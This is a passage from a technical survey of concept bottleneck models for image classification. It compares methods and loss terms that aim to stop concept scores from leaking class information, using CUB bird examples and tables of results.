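Suppose the logits for "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" both have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, with a correlation of 0.8. Each feature then has a probability of 50%. If the user confirms the yellow belly, its logit rises to 5.2 and the probability of a yellow breast rises to about 97%. Applying Bayes' rule exactly to the same distribution gives about 65%. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, such oversized shifts cause the stochastic model's accuracy to drop after the first few corrections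 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of object photographs.

### Latent classes and a three-term loss

The latent class model makes the exact update easy. It assumes a number of hidden types, or latent classes, each with a typical combination of concepts. Given the type, the concepts are independent:

$$p_\theta(c \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x) \prod_j p_{kj}(x)^{c_j}\,(1-p_{kj}(x))^{1-c_j}$$

Here $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability of type $k$, and $p_{kj}(x)$ is the probability of concept $j$ within that type. Suppose two types are equally likely. A bird of the yellow type has a 90% chance of a yellow belly and a 90% chance of a yellow breast, while both chances are 10% for the other type. When a user confirms the yellow belly, the probability of the yellow type rises to 90%, and the probability of a yellow breast rises from 50% to 82%.

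Training minimises

$$-\log \hat{p}(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p_\theta(c \mid x) \;-\; \alpha \log p_\phi(y \mid c)$$

The first term is the species loss on concepts drawn from the model, and the second is the concept loss for the whole combination of concepts. The third trains the label predictor on the true concepts, as independent training does, so that it can handle an image whose concepts have all been corrected. On CIFAR-10, removing this third term lowered the average accuracy over the course of the corrections from 84.5% to 82.7% and left accuracy without corrections unchanged. A hard CBM and a stochastic CBM each gained about a point when the term was added.

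The method compares well with its predecessors on CUB. The last column is the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the correct combination of all 112 values.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after five corrections | Loss for the full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 95.2% | 67.3% | 76.8% | 16.6 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortized | 95.4% | 69.9% | 87.5% | 9.2 |
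| Latent class CBM | 96.1% | 72.4% | 96.9% | 1.2 |

A loss of 1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 30% for the exact row of concept labels, and a loss of 16.6 to about one in 17 million. This improvement is large given that concept accuracy rose by less than one point, but it would be expected if the model had learned the table of species. CUB's class-level labels contain only 200 distinct rows, the search for the best model allowed up to 200 latent classes, and the starting values come from clustering those rows.

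Types do not match species exactly, since one latent class contains blackbirds, a crow, a cowbird and an ani, all uniformly black. Still, a model that splits its probability among a few species and has learned their rows would produce all the figures in the table, including the steep rise after five corrections. The paper's leakage tests cannot show whether the model works this way, because they use only the two CIFAR datasets, and a lookup would pass the shuffled-label test anyway.

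λ also matters when concepts are binary. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raised the latent class model's accuracy from 71.2% to 75.0%, but also increased concept errors by about 0.5 per image, out of 143 concepts. The species loss may be distorting a few concepts, as with the tailless cats. However, corrections worked slightly better at the lower λ, which is evidence against a harmful code.

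### How 0s and 1s can still encode a class

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the class that soft concepts add to hard ones. This definition excludes any class information that the hard values themselves carry, which can be substantial. For example, a jointly trained model could use eight of its 112 concepts to encode the species instead of predicting those concepts. If half of those eight values happened to be right, concept accuracy would fall by only 3.6 points.

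Mahinpei and colleagues found that random binary concepts carried class information even in their true values, so a code does not require false values either. They warn that leakage may remain a problem whatever form the concepts take.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, respond by abolishing the trained label predictor. Their model, SupCBM, asks GPT-4 for five visible parts of each class and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed beak". A fixed table $M$ records which concepts belong to which class, and the score for class $y$ is the sum of its concepts' probabilities:

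$$s_y = \sum_i \hat{c}_i M_{iy}$$

If fur and tail are the only concepts for both cats and dogs, the two classes always get equal scores, whichever concept has the higher probability. On CUB, SupCBM identified 86.0% of the birds, compared with 86.4% for a classifier that used the image features directly.

The table removes the private code, but Sun and colleagues label the training images in a way that encourages the class-before-concept shortcut. For each image, they consider only the concepts listed for its true class. CLIP then picks the two best descriptions of each part from that list, and every other concept is labelled absent. If "yellow belly" is on the goldfinch's list but not on another yellow-bellied bird's, it is labelled absent in every image of the second bird. The network can fit such labels best by recognising the class, and the species loss, which also trains the concept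 layer, encourages the same shortcut.

Sun and colleagues tested for leakage by deleting the most important concepts from trained models. They reasoned that a model without leakage should lose accuracy faster, and SupCBM lost accuracy fastest on CIFAR-100 and a flower dataset. But a lookup model's accuracy would collapse too, because deleting its concept scores also deletes the class prediction they encode.

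### Exchanging the parts of different models

A private code between a model's concept predictor and its label predictor should fail when either part is replaced with one from another model. Suppose one model scores fur above tail for cats and tail above fur for dogs, and another, trained separately, does the opposite. Each model labels every animal correctly on its own, but if the label predictor of one receives the scores of the other, it labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

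The exchange can also be part of training. One can train two joint models side by side and, half of the time, send each concept predictor's scores to the other model's label predictor. This discourages codes that only a concept predictor and its own label predictor share, but the scores may still not mean what their names suggest. Models that start from the same pretrained network may learn the same code, and a flexible label predictor may learn to recognise which concept predictor produced the scores and use a different code for each.

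*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) trains a single concept predictor with five label predictors at once. The loss is the average of the five species losses plus λ times the concept loss. Five linear predictors with the same inputs would end up nearly identical, so each one receives the concept scores with a different random fifth set to zero.

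This dropout probably discourages fragile codes more than the number of predictors does. If it deletes the fur score in the cat-and-dog example, the whole tail score replaces the small difference between the two scores, and multiplying it by 500 produces a confident "dog" for every image. To avoid this, the label predictor has to use smaller weights or spread the code over many concepts.

An optional further phase penalises each label predictor for relying on unreliable concepts. The penalty multiplies the sensitivity of the species loss to a concept's score by a measure of that concept's unreliability. This measure combines the concept's error on validation images with the disagreement between separately trained concept predictors.

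They tested all this by swapping parts between five separately trained models. One task used drawings of coloured shapes, with 10 concepts and five classes, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

| λ | Training | Accuracy with own parts | Accuracy after swapping | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint, one label predictor | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | Joint, one label predictor | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
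| 0.1 | Five label predictors | 100% | 48.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | Five, with penalty | 100% | 50.5% | 62.3% |
| 0.01 | Joint, one label predictor | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | Five label predictors | 100% | 27.1% | 52.9% |

At λ = 0.1, using five label predictors nearly doubles the accuracy after swapping, although results for individual pairs vary by more than 20 points. The concepts are still poor. Raising λ to 1 solves the problem completely with a single label predictor, so on this task the new method does only part of what a stronger concept loss does.

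On CUB, with λ = 1, swapping parts lowered the accuracy of the ordinary joint models by only 0.5 points, from 70.7% to 70.2%, and that of the models with five label predictors by 0.8 points. The penalty therefore had little to correct, and it lowered accuracy with the models' own parts from 71.4% to 69.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

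The swap does not support that conclusion, because lookup models would also pass the test. If two concept predictors both recognise a goldfinch and output the goldfinch's row of concept values, their label predictors are interchangeable, regardless of which part of the photograph the scores came from. All these models also start from the same pretrained network, which makes a shared code more likely.

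One of their own examples points towards a lookup. Five ordinary joint models looked at a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird that the classifier mistook for a shiny cowbird. All five agreed on the black plumage but not on two other concepts:

| Concept | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey legs | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| All-purpose bill | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

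The leg and bill rows rise and fall together, although legs and bills are different parts of the bird. Separate detectors would be unlikely to make matching mistakes, but models that predicted different species and set the leg and bill values to match would produce this pattern. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez instead treat the leg colour as a single contested concept that decided the prediction.

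## Loss terms that penalise excess information

Separate training and binary concepts limit how the label predictor can use extra information in the scores. Another approach adds a loss term that grows with the amount of that information, so that training penalises leakage.

### The information bottleneck principle

Most of these terms derive from the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. Let $X$ be the input, $T$ the target to predict, and $Z$ a representation computed from $X$. The principle is to choose the $Z$ that minimises

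$$I(X;Z) - \beta I(Z;T)$$

The first term measures all the information $Z$ contains about the input, and the second measures the part that helps predict the target. $\beta$ sets their relative weight. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input contains about the target, and minimal if it keeps no other information.

In a CBM, the target in the information bottleneck principle can be either the concept or the class, and this choice determines which information counts as excess. For example, the "black wings" score carries half a bit of information beyond wing colour, which helps separate goldfinches from orioles. That half bit is excess if the target is wing colour, but the principle keeps it if the target is the species.

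### Predicting the score from the concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, take the concept as the target. They point out that the ordinary concept loss makes each score contain its concept but does not stop it from containing other things. In the extreme case, a score could encode the whole photograph and still predict "black wings" perfectly. Their minimal CBM therefore penalises

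$$I(Z_j;X|C_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z_j|x)}{p(z_j|c_j)}\right]$$

where $C_j$ is the true value of concept $j$ and $Z_j$ is its score, here a logit. This is the information about the photograph that the score contains beyond the concept. It is zero only if the scores of all black-winged birds follow the same distribution, whatever else the photographs show.

The difficulty is the denominator $p(z_j|c_j)$, the distribution of scores over all images with a given concept value, which nobody knows. Almudévar and colleagues replace it with a "representation head" $q(z_j|c_j)$, which predicts the score from the true concept alone. The penalty becomes

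$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The new penalty exceeds the true information by the KL divergence between $p(z_j|c_j)$ and $q(z_j|c_j)$. It is therefore an upper bound on the true information, so a low penalty guarantees little excess information.

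To make this computable, they add noise to the scores. The image network outputs a mean $f_j(x)$, and the label predictor receives a random draw from a normal distribution around that mean, with variance $\sigma^2$. The head predicts a normal distribution with the same variance around a target $a(c_j)$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The KL divergence between two such distributions is their squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the full loss is

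$$L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j \frac{\big(f_j(x) - a(c_j)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of the new penalty. With fixed targets, the penalty amounts to a second concept loss, the squared error between the logit and a label recoded as 3 or −3. Cross-entropy mainly rewards a score for being on the right side of zero, while the squared error pulls every score towards a single value.

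The same head supplies the values for interventions. A minimal CBM takes the replacement score from $q(z_j|c_j)$, whereas Koh and colleagues used percentiles. A corrected concept therefore gets a score around 3 or −3. Training pulls the scores towards these values, so the label predictor learns from many scores like them.

### The penalty for a leaking score

Suppose "black wings" is the only concept in the four-species example, and $\sigma = 1$. A score that leaks might be slightly lower for goldfinches than for orioles:

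| Species | Black wings | Clean score | Penalty | Leaking score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | Present | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| Scott's oriole | Present | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.125 |
| Cardinal | Absent | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Yellow warbler | Absent | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The leaking scores correspond to probabilities of 0.92 and 0.97, so both still round to the right answer. Moving them apart raises the cross-entropy loss by only 0.006 per black-winged bird on average. The new penalty is 0.125, about 22 times as large.

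Because of the noise, a goldfinch often scores higher than an oriole, so the score only partly distinguishes them. The best label predictor can still use it to lower the species loss for these birds from 0.69 to 0.58. The leak therefore lowers the total loss as long as $\gamma$ is below about 0.9. A wider gap between the scores would lower the total loss only if $\gamma$ were smaller.

The bound is loose when scores are far from their targets. If every black-winged bird had a score of 5, the score would leak nothing, but the penalty would still be 2 for each image.

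### How much leakage the penalty removes

Almudévar and colleagues tested their model by withholding attributes that help determine the class and checking whether the scores still contained information about them. Two of their datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, consist of computer-generated scenes in which the task is to name an object's shape. In Shapes3D, they withheld the colours of the floor and wall. In CUB, they used 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes as concepts and withheld 15 others. They also tested on CIFAR-10 and AwA2, a dataset of 50 animal species.

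Leakage in the table is the share of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts reveal.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Leakage | 28.1% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| | Task accuracy | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | Leakage | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
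| | Task accuracy | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Leakage | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| | Task accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | Leakage | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| | Task accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | Leakage | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| | Task accuracy | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

On the synthetic scenes, a strong penalty removes the leakage completely and lowers accuracy to 25–30%, about the same as models with binary concepts. Most of the plain CBM's perfect accuracy must therefore have come from leaked information. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a drop should not count against the model, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga prefers to keep class information that the concepts lack.

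With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage is only 2.5%, yet the model classifies every shape correctly. The concepts alone support about 30% accuracy, so the concept scores must still encode the shape. The measure misses this because it tests for the floor and wall colours, and a network can encode the shape without them.

The penalty reduces leakage much less on real images. On CUB the reduction is about as large as the standard deviations, around 1 point, and on CIFAR-10 leakage hardly changes. The choice of $\gamma$ may partly explain this. On the synthetic scenes, $\gamma$ was set to 1, 3 and 5, and the leak survived at 1 and mostly disappeared at 3. The highest value was only 0.3 on CUB and AwA2 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which in the hand calculation is too low for the penalty to outweigh the benefit of leaking.

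The penalty is better at removing information that is useless for the task, such as the object's orientation in Shapes3D. The plain CBM's scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, while the minimal CBM's removed none at any penalty strength, since no other part of the loss rewards keeping that information. Concept accuracy fell only slightly; on CUB, it was 96.3% without the penalty and 95.8% with the strong penalty.

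In intervention tests on the three real datasets, correcting several concepts sometimes made plain CBMs worse. The minimal CBMs with weak and medium penalties responded best when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where no model leaked much, all the methods performed almost equally. The minimal CBMs with the strong penalty leaked least but did not give the best results, so part of the minimal CBMs' benefit probably comes from their well-defined replacement values.

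In a less favourable independent test, Alshami and colleagues trained a minimal CBM with $\gamma = 0.3$ on PartImageNet, a dataset with only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concepts reaches about 12% accuracy on this dataset, and the models with binary concepts reached 9–10%. The minimal CBM reached 72%, so its concept scores must have leaked heavily.

On CUB, their minimal CBM had the highest task accuracy of the six models, 74%, but its concept accuracy was only 72%. Always answering "absent" would score higher, and Almudévar and colleagues report 95.8% for the same $\gamma$. The training, or the way scores were converted to yes-or-no answers, must have differed, so the CUB result is weak evidence about the method itself.

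### Compressing the concepts while predicting the class

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, apply the principle with the class as the target. They describe a CBM as a chain from the photograph $X$ to image features $Z$, concepts $C$ and class $Y$, and maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta I(X;C)$$

The first term rewards features that support the concepts, the second rewards concepts that predict the class, and the third penalises all information the concepts $C$ carry about the photograph. The third term compresses $C$ directly because irrelevant information could still pass from the features to the concepts if only the features were compressed.

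This objective does not compare the scores with the true concepts. If the "black wings" score leaks half a bit about the species, $I(C;Y)$ rises by 0.5 and the penalty $\beta I(X;C)$ rises by $0.5\beta$, so the gain exceeds the penalty for any $\beta$ below 1. Galliamov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ and tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. The objective discourages storing the lighting or the background, but it does not discourage storing class information.

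To obtain a loss they can train with, they rewrite the objective in terms of entropies:

$$H(Y) - H(Y|C) + (1-\beta)H(C) - H(C|Z) + \beta H(C|X)$$

The bounded version, IB$_B$, replaces $H(C|X)$ with $H(C|Z)$, which is never larger if the concepts depend on the photograph only through the features. It then replaces the unknown conditional entropies with cross-entropies, which are never smaller. This is the variational step, in which a network's predicted distribution stands in for the true one. With $L_C$ as the concept loss, the loss to minimise is

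$$L_Y + (1-\beta)\big[L_C - H(C)\big]$$

The explicit penalty on $I(X;C)$ has disappeared, leaving a smaller weight on the concept loss and a bonus for entropy. In the implementation, the model predicts a mean and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each concept and adds noise with that standard deviation to the mean. The entropy is $\sum_j \log \sigma_j$ up to a constant, so the bonus rewards noisier scores. Noise can reduce leakage by obscuring small differences in the scores, but it affects legitimate evidence for the concept as well as excess information.

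The estimator version, IB$_E$, keeps the penalty and treats $H(Y)$ and $H(C)$ as constants:

$$L_Y + L_C + \beta\big(I(X;C) - \rho\big)$$

The constant $\rho$ has no effect on training. The estimate of $I(X;C)$ is the average of $\log p(c|x) - \log p(c)$, which compares how probable a set of concept scores is given the photograph it came from with how probable it is across a random sample of other photographs.

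### Which gradients reach the image network

The bounded version failed at first. The table shows the results for a soft, jointly trained CBM on CUB with class-level labels.

| Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95.6% | 70.8% |
| IB$_B$, all gradients | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| IB$_B$, large gradients clipped | 94.8% | 66.3% |
| IB$_B$, entropy gradient kept out of the image network | 95.8% | 72.6% |
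| IB$_E$ | 95.8% | 72.7% |

Galliamov and colleagues suspect that the gradient of the entropy term damages the image features. In the version that works, this term trains only the small layers after the image network, while the species and concept losses still train everything. The entropy term therefore cannot directly remove class information from the features. It can only change how the later layers process the features and how much noise those layers add.

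Across several types of CBM on CUB, both versions raised species accuracy, usually by one to three points, and changed concept accuracy by less than one point. For example, IB$_B$ raised the accuracy of an intervention-aware CEM from 75.9% to 77.8%. On AwA2 the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. On aPY, a dataset of 32 everyday categories, the soft joint model rose from 79.7% to 85.0% with IB$_B$ and 86.0% with IB$_E$. The length of training can matter more than the penalty. Training the unpenalised CUB model for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its accuracy to 79.5%, and IB$_E$ added another 1.5 points.

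The penalties also lowered the oracle impurity score (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 4.7 to 2.0 for the soft joint CBM and from 8.7 to about 6.1 for the intervention-aware CEM. Without the half of the concepts that best predict the species, the CBM's impurity was 16.3 with no penalty and 13.2 with IB$_E$, so most of the leakage caused by an incomplete concept set remained.

Compression is a doubtful explanation for these improvements. For the soft joint CBM, the penalties raised the estimated $I(X;C)$. Galliamov and colleagues respond that the plain model compresses too much and discards useful features, while theirs compresses selectively. But changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly affected accuracy, which is odd if the strength of compression matters. The added noise is a simpler possible explanation. They did not test $\beta = 0$, which would have separated the effect of the noise in IB$_E$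 from that of its penalty.

They also prove that the penalised model has a tighter guarantee on its error for new images, provided that $\beta$ is small enough. With the 4,796 training images of CUB and the usual 95% confidence, $\beta$ must be below about 0.002, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiments, which used $\beta = 0.5$.

In the intervention experiments, they report that accuracy rises with each additional group of corrected concepts, whereas the accuracy of the plain soft joint model falls partway through. On CUB, accuracy averaged over the corrections was 54.4% for the plain model and 65.6% with IB$_B$. The 65.6% average is hard to reconcile with a steady rise from 72.6%, since the average would then have to be above 72.6%. The two experiments may have used different trained models.

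### Penalising task leakage directly

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise the leakage score itself. Their model, f-CBM, classifies articles from text and a picture, or from text alone, using CLIP features. The loss is

$$L_Y + \lambda L_C + \mu \sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{CTL}}_i^{\,2}$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{CTL}}_i$ is an estimate of the CTL of concept $i$ and $\mu$ is the weight of the penalty. Unlike the previous objective, this one subtracts the class information in the true concept. Squaring also penalises a score that contains less class information than its concept.

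Training needs an estimate that changes smoothly with the scores, which sorting them into bins does not provide. Moreau and colleagues instead estimate the density of the scores by placing a small bell curve on each one and adding the curves up, once for all examples and once for each class. Each example contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its score's density within its own class to its density overall. The weight of the penalty grows from zero during training so that the model can learn the concepts first.

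The width of the curves, $1.06\,s\,N^{-1/5}$, limits what the penalty can detect. Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $N$ is the number of examples. If the "black wings" score is 0.90 for goldfinches, 0.97 for orioles and 0.05 for the other two species, the width for 1,000 images is 0.12. This is larger than the 0.07 gap between goldfinches and orioles, so the two groups blur together and the estimate detects only about an eighth of the leak. The problem is smaller for concepts with more evenly spread values, like those in the paper. The penalty, like CTL, can also miss a class encoded in the order of two scores.

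f-CBM has a second new component, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) as label predictor. It passes each concept score through its own learned curve before adding up the results, which makes it more flexible than a linear layer and still easy to plot. They tested both components on N24News, using news articles with pictures in four categories:

| Change | Task accuracy | Concept error | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
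| Linear layer → KAN | 98.11% → 98.04% | 0.220 → 0.107 | 0.208 → 0.145 |
| No leakage loss → leakage loss | 98.18% → 97.97% | 0.170 → 0.158 | 0.279 → 0.075 |

The fall from 0.208 to 0.145 is thus the effect of the KAN, and the leakage loss has a much larger one. The figures in both rows have the same overall averages, which suggests that each number averages over models with and without the other component. In their main results, the model with both has a CTL of 0.005. If that is the same model, one can work out the other three combinations:

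| Label predictor | CTL without leakage loss | CTL with leakage loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | About 0.27 | About 0.15 |
| KAN | About 0.29 | 0.005 |

On this reading, the KAN does not reduce leakage by itself. It helps only when the leakage loss removes the hidden information, perhaps because a more flexible label predictor relies less on that information.

The main comparison covers four datasets. The independent CBM in the table has a linear label predictor. CT-CBM is an earlier method that selects easily detected concepts and uses a temporary side channel during training.

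| Dataset | Measure | Independent CBM | CT-CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (text) | Task accuracy | 86.6% | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| | CTL | 0.028 | 0.244 | 0.005 |
| CUB, 15 species | Task accuracy | 66.2% | 70.2% | 79.3% |
| | CTL | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

As on AG News, f-CBM leaked far less than CT-CBM on the text dataset DBpedia and on N24News, with similar accuracy. On CUB, the leakage scores were close, and with a larger CLIP model f-CBM leaked more than the independent CBM (0.045 against 0.025).

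The CUB experiment also differs from the usual one because Moreau and colleagues reduced the dataset to 15 species and gave the model a text description of each bird, written from that bird's concept labels. The model can therefore predict a concept such as black wings from the text, without detecting it in the image.

When concepts were corrected on N24News, only f-CBM improved consistently. CT-CBM got worse, and the independent CBM improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. f-CBM had little room to improve, since it already classified 97.7% of the articles correctly.

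### Why the penalties do not exclude the lookup

Under class-level labels, a model can satisfy all these penalties by recognising the species and looking up its concepts. This is a deduction from the formulas. Saralajew and colleagues make a related observation, that even binary concepts can identify the species under such labels, but they do not discuss these penalties.

None of these loss terms depends on which pixels a concept score came from. If a minimal CBM always recognises the species, it can output exactly 3 for every concept in the species' row and −3 for every other concept, which makes the penalty zero. In f-CBM, the leakage loss for such a model is also zero, because the predicted concepts equal the labels and therefore contain the same class information. The term $I(X;C)$ of Galliamov and colleagues is not zero, but it has the same value as for a set of perfect detectors, because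 both models produce the same row for every photograph.

The minimal CBM's penalty can even be lower for the lookup than for a detector that relies on what the image shows. If a goldfinch's wings are hidden behind a branch, such a detector might output 0, which indicates neither presence nor absence. The class-level label still marks black wings as present, so the target is 3 and the penalty is $3^2/2 = 4.5$. A lookup model outputs 3 and has zero penalty.

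The same happens when the species is uncertain. The score that minimises the expected penalty is $3(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the concept given the photograph. This score is 2.4 for the earlier photograph, which shows only the head of a bird that is 90% likely to be a goldfinch. A larger $\gamma$ therefore strengthens the incentive to infer concepts from the species, as a larger $\lambda$ does.

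Tests by Alshami and colleagues show no clear improvement in grounding. Grad-CAM estimated that 26% of the evidence for a concept lay on the correct part of the bird for the minimal CBM, compared with 28% for a plain CBM. Another attribution method gave 29% for the minimal CBM and 22% for the plain one, so the ranking depends on the method. On the SUB images with one altered feature, the minimal CBM still reported the old attribute in 41% of cases, compared with 39% for the plain CBM. The minimal CBM's low concept accuracy makes this result weak evidence, but the result gives no reason to think that the penalty prevents the shortcut.

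The penalties change when each image has its own concept labels. If half of a species' photographs show a concept, a minimal CBM whose concept scores depend only on the species can do no better than a score of 0, which incurs a penalty of 4.5 on every image. The leakage loss of Moreau and colleagues can also penalise a lookup, because predicting black wings for every goldfinch, including those labelled otherwise, may give more information about the species than the true labels do.

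However, like CTL, the loss works poorly with noisy labels. A network that detects black wings more reliably than the crowdworkers did counts as leaking, and the penalty pushes it to be less accurate.

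## Objectives that tie each concept to its evidence in the image

The information penalties do not prevent a model from identifying the species and looking up its concepts. To discourage this, training has to include something that the model cannot get right from the species alone. The simplest way to do this is to change the concept labels.

### Weighting labels by the worker's certainty

Saralajew and colleagues train on CUB's per-image labels with a concept loss that takes the worker's certainty into account. It multiplies the cross-entropy for image $i$ and concept $j$ by a weight:

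$$L_C = -\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\big[c_{ij}\log \hat{p}_{ij} + (1-c_{ij})\log(1-\hat{p}_{ij})\big]$$

Each label is weighted by the worker's certainty, with a weight of 0.1 for certainty 1 (not visible), 0.4 for 2, 0.75 for 3 and 1 for 4 (definite).

Random mistakes in these labels do limited harm. If workers overlook black wings 18% of the time, the score that minimises the loss is 0.82, which still rounds to the right answer. Mistakes that correlate with the species do more harm. A worker who sees only a goldfinch's head and marks "yellow belly" anyway creates a label that trains the model to infer the belly's colour from the head.

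Low weights reduce the influence of such guesses, but they also reduce the loss of a lookup that predicts concepts from the species alone. This is because they discount the labels for hidden parts, where a lookup and a detector disagree most. Suppose 40 of 60 goldfinch photographs clearly show black wings, and the wings are hidden in the other 20, where the worker marks them absent with certainty 1. A perfect detector has zero loss. A lookup gives all 60 photographs the same score. Without weights, its best score is 0.67 and its total loss is 38.2. With weights, its best score is 0.95 and its total loss is 8.0, so the detector's advantage shrinks by almost four fifths.

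Saralajew and colleagues trained their 33-pixel BagNet model with this loss. The strongest patch for a concept was close to the right part in 48% of cases, compared with 42% when the model was trained on class-level labels. The model's AUC for the workers' labels was only 0.70, though a CEM and a CBM trained on per-image labels did worse, at 0.67 and 0.64. They did not train the BagNet model on per-image labels without the weights, so how much the weights contributed is unknown. They also did not test it on birds with altered features. In the SUB tests of Bader and colleagues, which did use such birds, CBMs trained on per-image labels predicted the new feature only about 30% of the time.

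### Training on the location of each concept

A label can also include where the concept is. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, use such labels to train an evidence-aligned CBM, or EA-CBM. A CLIP image network divides the photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 positions and computes a vector $F(p)$ for each position $p$. Every concept has a filter $w_j$, a learned vector of the same length, which produces a map of evidence:

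$$e_j(p) = w_j \cdot F(p) + b_j, \qquad z_j = \text{average of } e_j(p) \text{ over all positions}$$

The label predictor is a linear layer that receives the averages $z_j$, so the map shows exactly how much each grid position contributed to the concept score.

Three extra losses use region labels, which the model needs only during training. The losses apply to concepts that are present and visible. On CUB, the regions are squares around the annotated body parts, with sides from 12% of the bird's length for an eye to 32% for a wing. Other datasets have outlines or boxes drawn by people.

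Region-filter matching averages the vectors inside the region into one vector $r$, which should resemble the filter of its own concept more than any other filter:

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(r, w_j)/0.12)}{\sum_d \exp(\cos(r, w_d)/0.12)}$$

With only two concepts, "black wings" and "yellow belly", the loss is 0.36 if the wing region has a similarity of 0.5 to the "black wings" filter and 0.4 to the "yellow belly" filter. The loss rises to 0.69 if both similarities are 0.5. On CUB, the sum also includes other true concepts in the same region, such as wing pattern, so correct filters compete with each other. This does not seem to have hurt concept prediction.

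Matching does not stop the filter from responding elsewhere, so spatial grounding penalises negative evidence inside the region and positive evidence outside it:

$$L_{\text{ground}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\underset{\text{inside}}{\text{mean}}\; s\big(-\tilde{e}_j(p)/0.2\big) + \underset{\text{outside}}{\text{mean}}\; s\big(\tilde{e}_j(p)/0.2\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde{e}_j$ is the evidence without the constant $b_j$, and $s(u) = \log(1+e^u)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,u)$. Taking separate averages gives a small part, such as an eye, as much influence as a large part, such as a wing.

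The last loss uses matched perturbations. The training program blurs the concept's region in one copy of the photograph and a region of similar size elsewhere on the bird in another. Let $\Delta_t$ and $\Delta_c$ be the resulting changes in the concept score for the target and the control. The loss is

$$L_{\text{pert}} = s(0.25 - \Delta_c + \Delta_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}s(0.25 + \Delta_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi(\Delta_c)$$

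where $\psi$ grows with the size of the change in either direction. Suppose blurring the wings lowers the "black wings" score by 2 and blurring the tail lowers it by 0.1. The loss is then 0.26. A model that reads the wing colour off the bird's face changes its score in neither case, and its loss is 1.24. Unlike the information penalties, this loss can penalise a lookup even when all images of a species share the same labels.

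### What the region losses change on CUB

Yan and colleagues trained EA-CBM on CUB's per-image labels for all 312 attributes, 278 of which have a region. It identified 86.0% of the birds, compared with 84.4% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP network and 79.7% for a sequential CBM.

On CUB, EA-CBM predicted concepts with a mean average precision of 32.1%, barely more than the 31.6% of the best other CBM. Mean average precision is high when images with a concept score above images without it, and random scores would get roughly 10%. The concept labels therefore remain hard to predict.

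The largest difference was in localisation, measured with the 90-by-90-pixel box of Huang and colleagues. The box around the strongest evidence contained the right part in 98.4% of cases, compared with 56.2% for the best of twelve other CBMs. On five other datasets, which include household objects, building facades and faces, the lead was 8.6 to 30.2 points.

The table shows what each loss contributes, with one training run per row. The last column shows how often covering the correct part of the bird lowered the score more than covering other areas did (chance is 50%).

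| Region losses used | Species accuracy | Concept precision | Box contains the part | Larger drop for the right part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 32.8% | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Matching | 86.0% | 33.0% | 96.5% | 67.4% |
| Matching and grounding | 86.1% | 32.1% | 98.2% | 66.6% |
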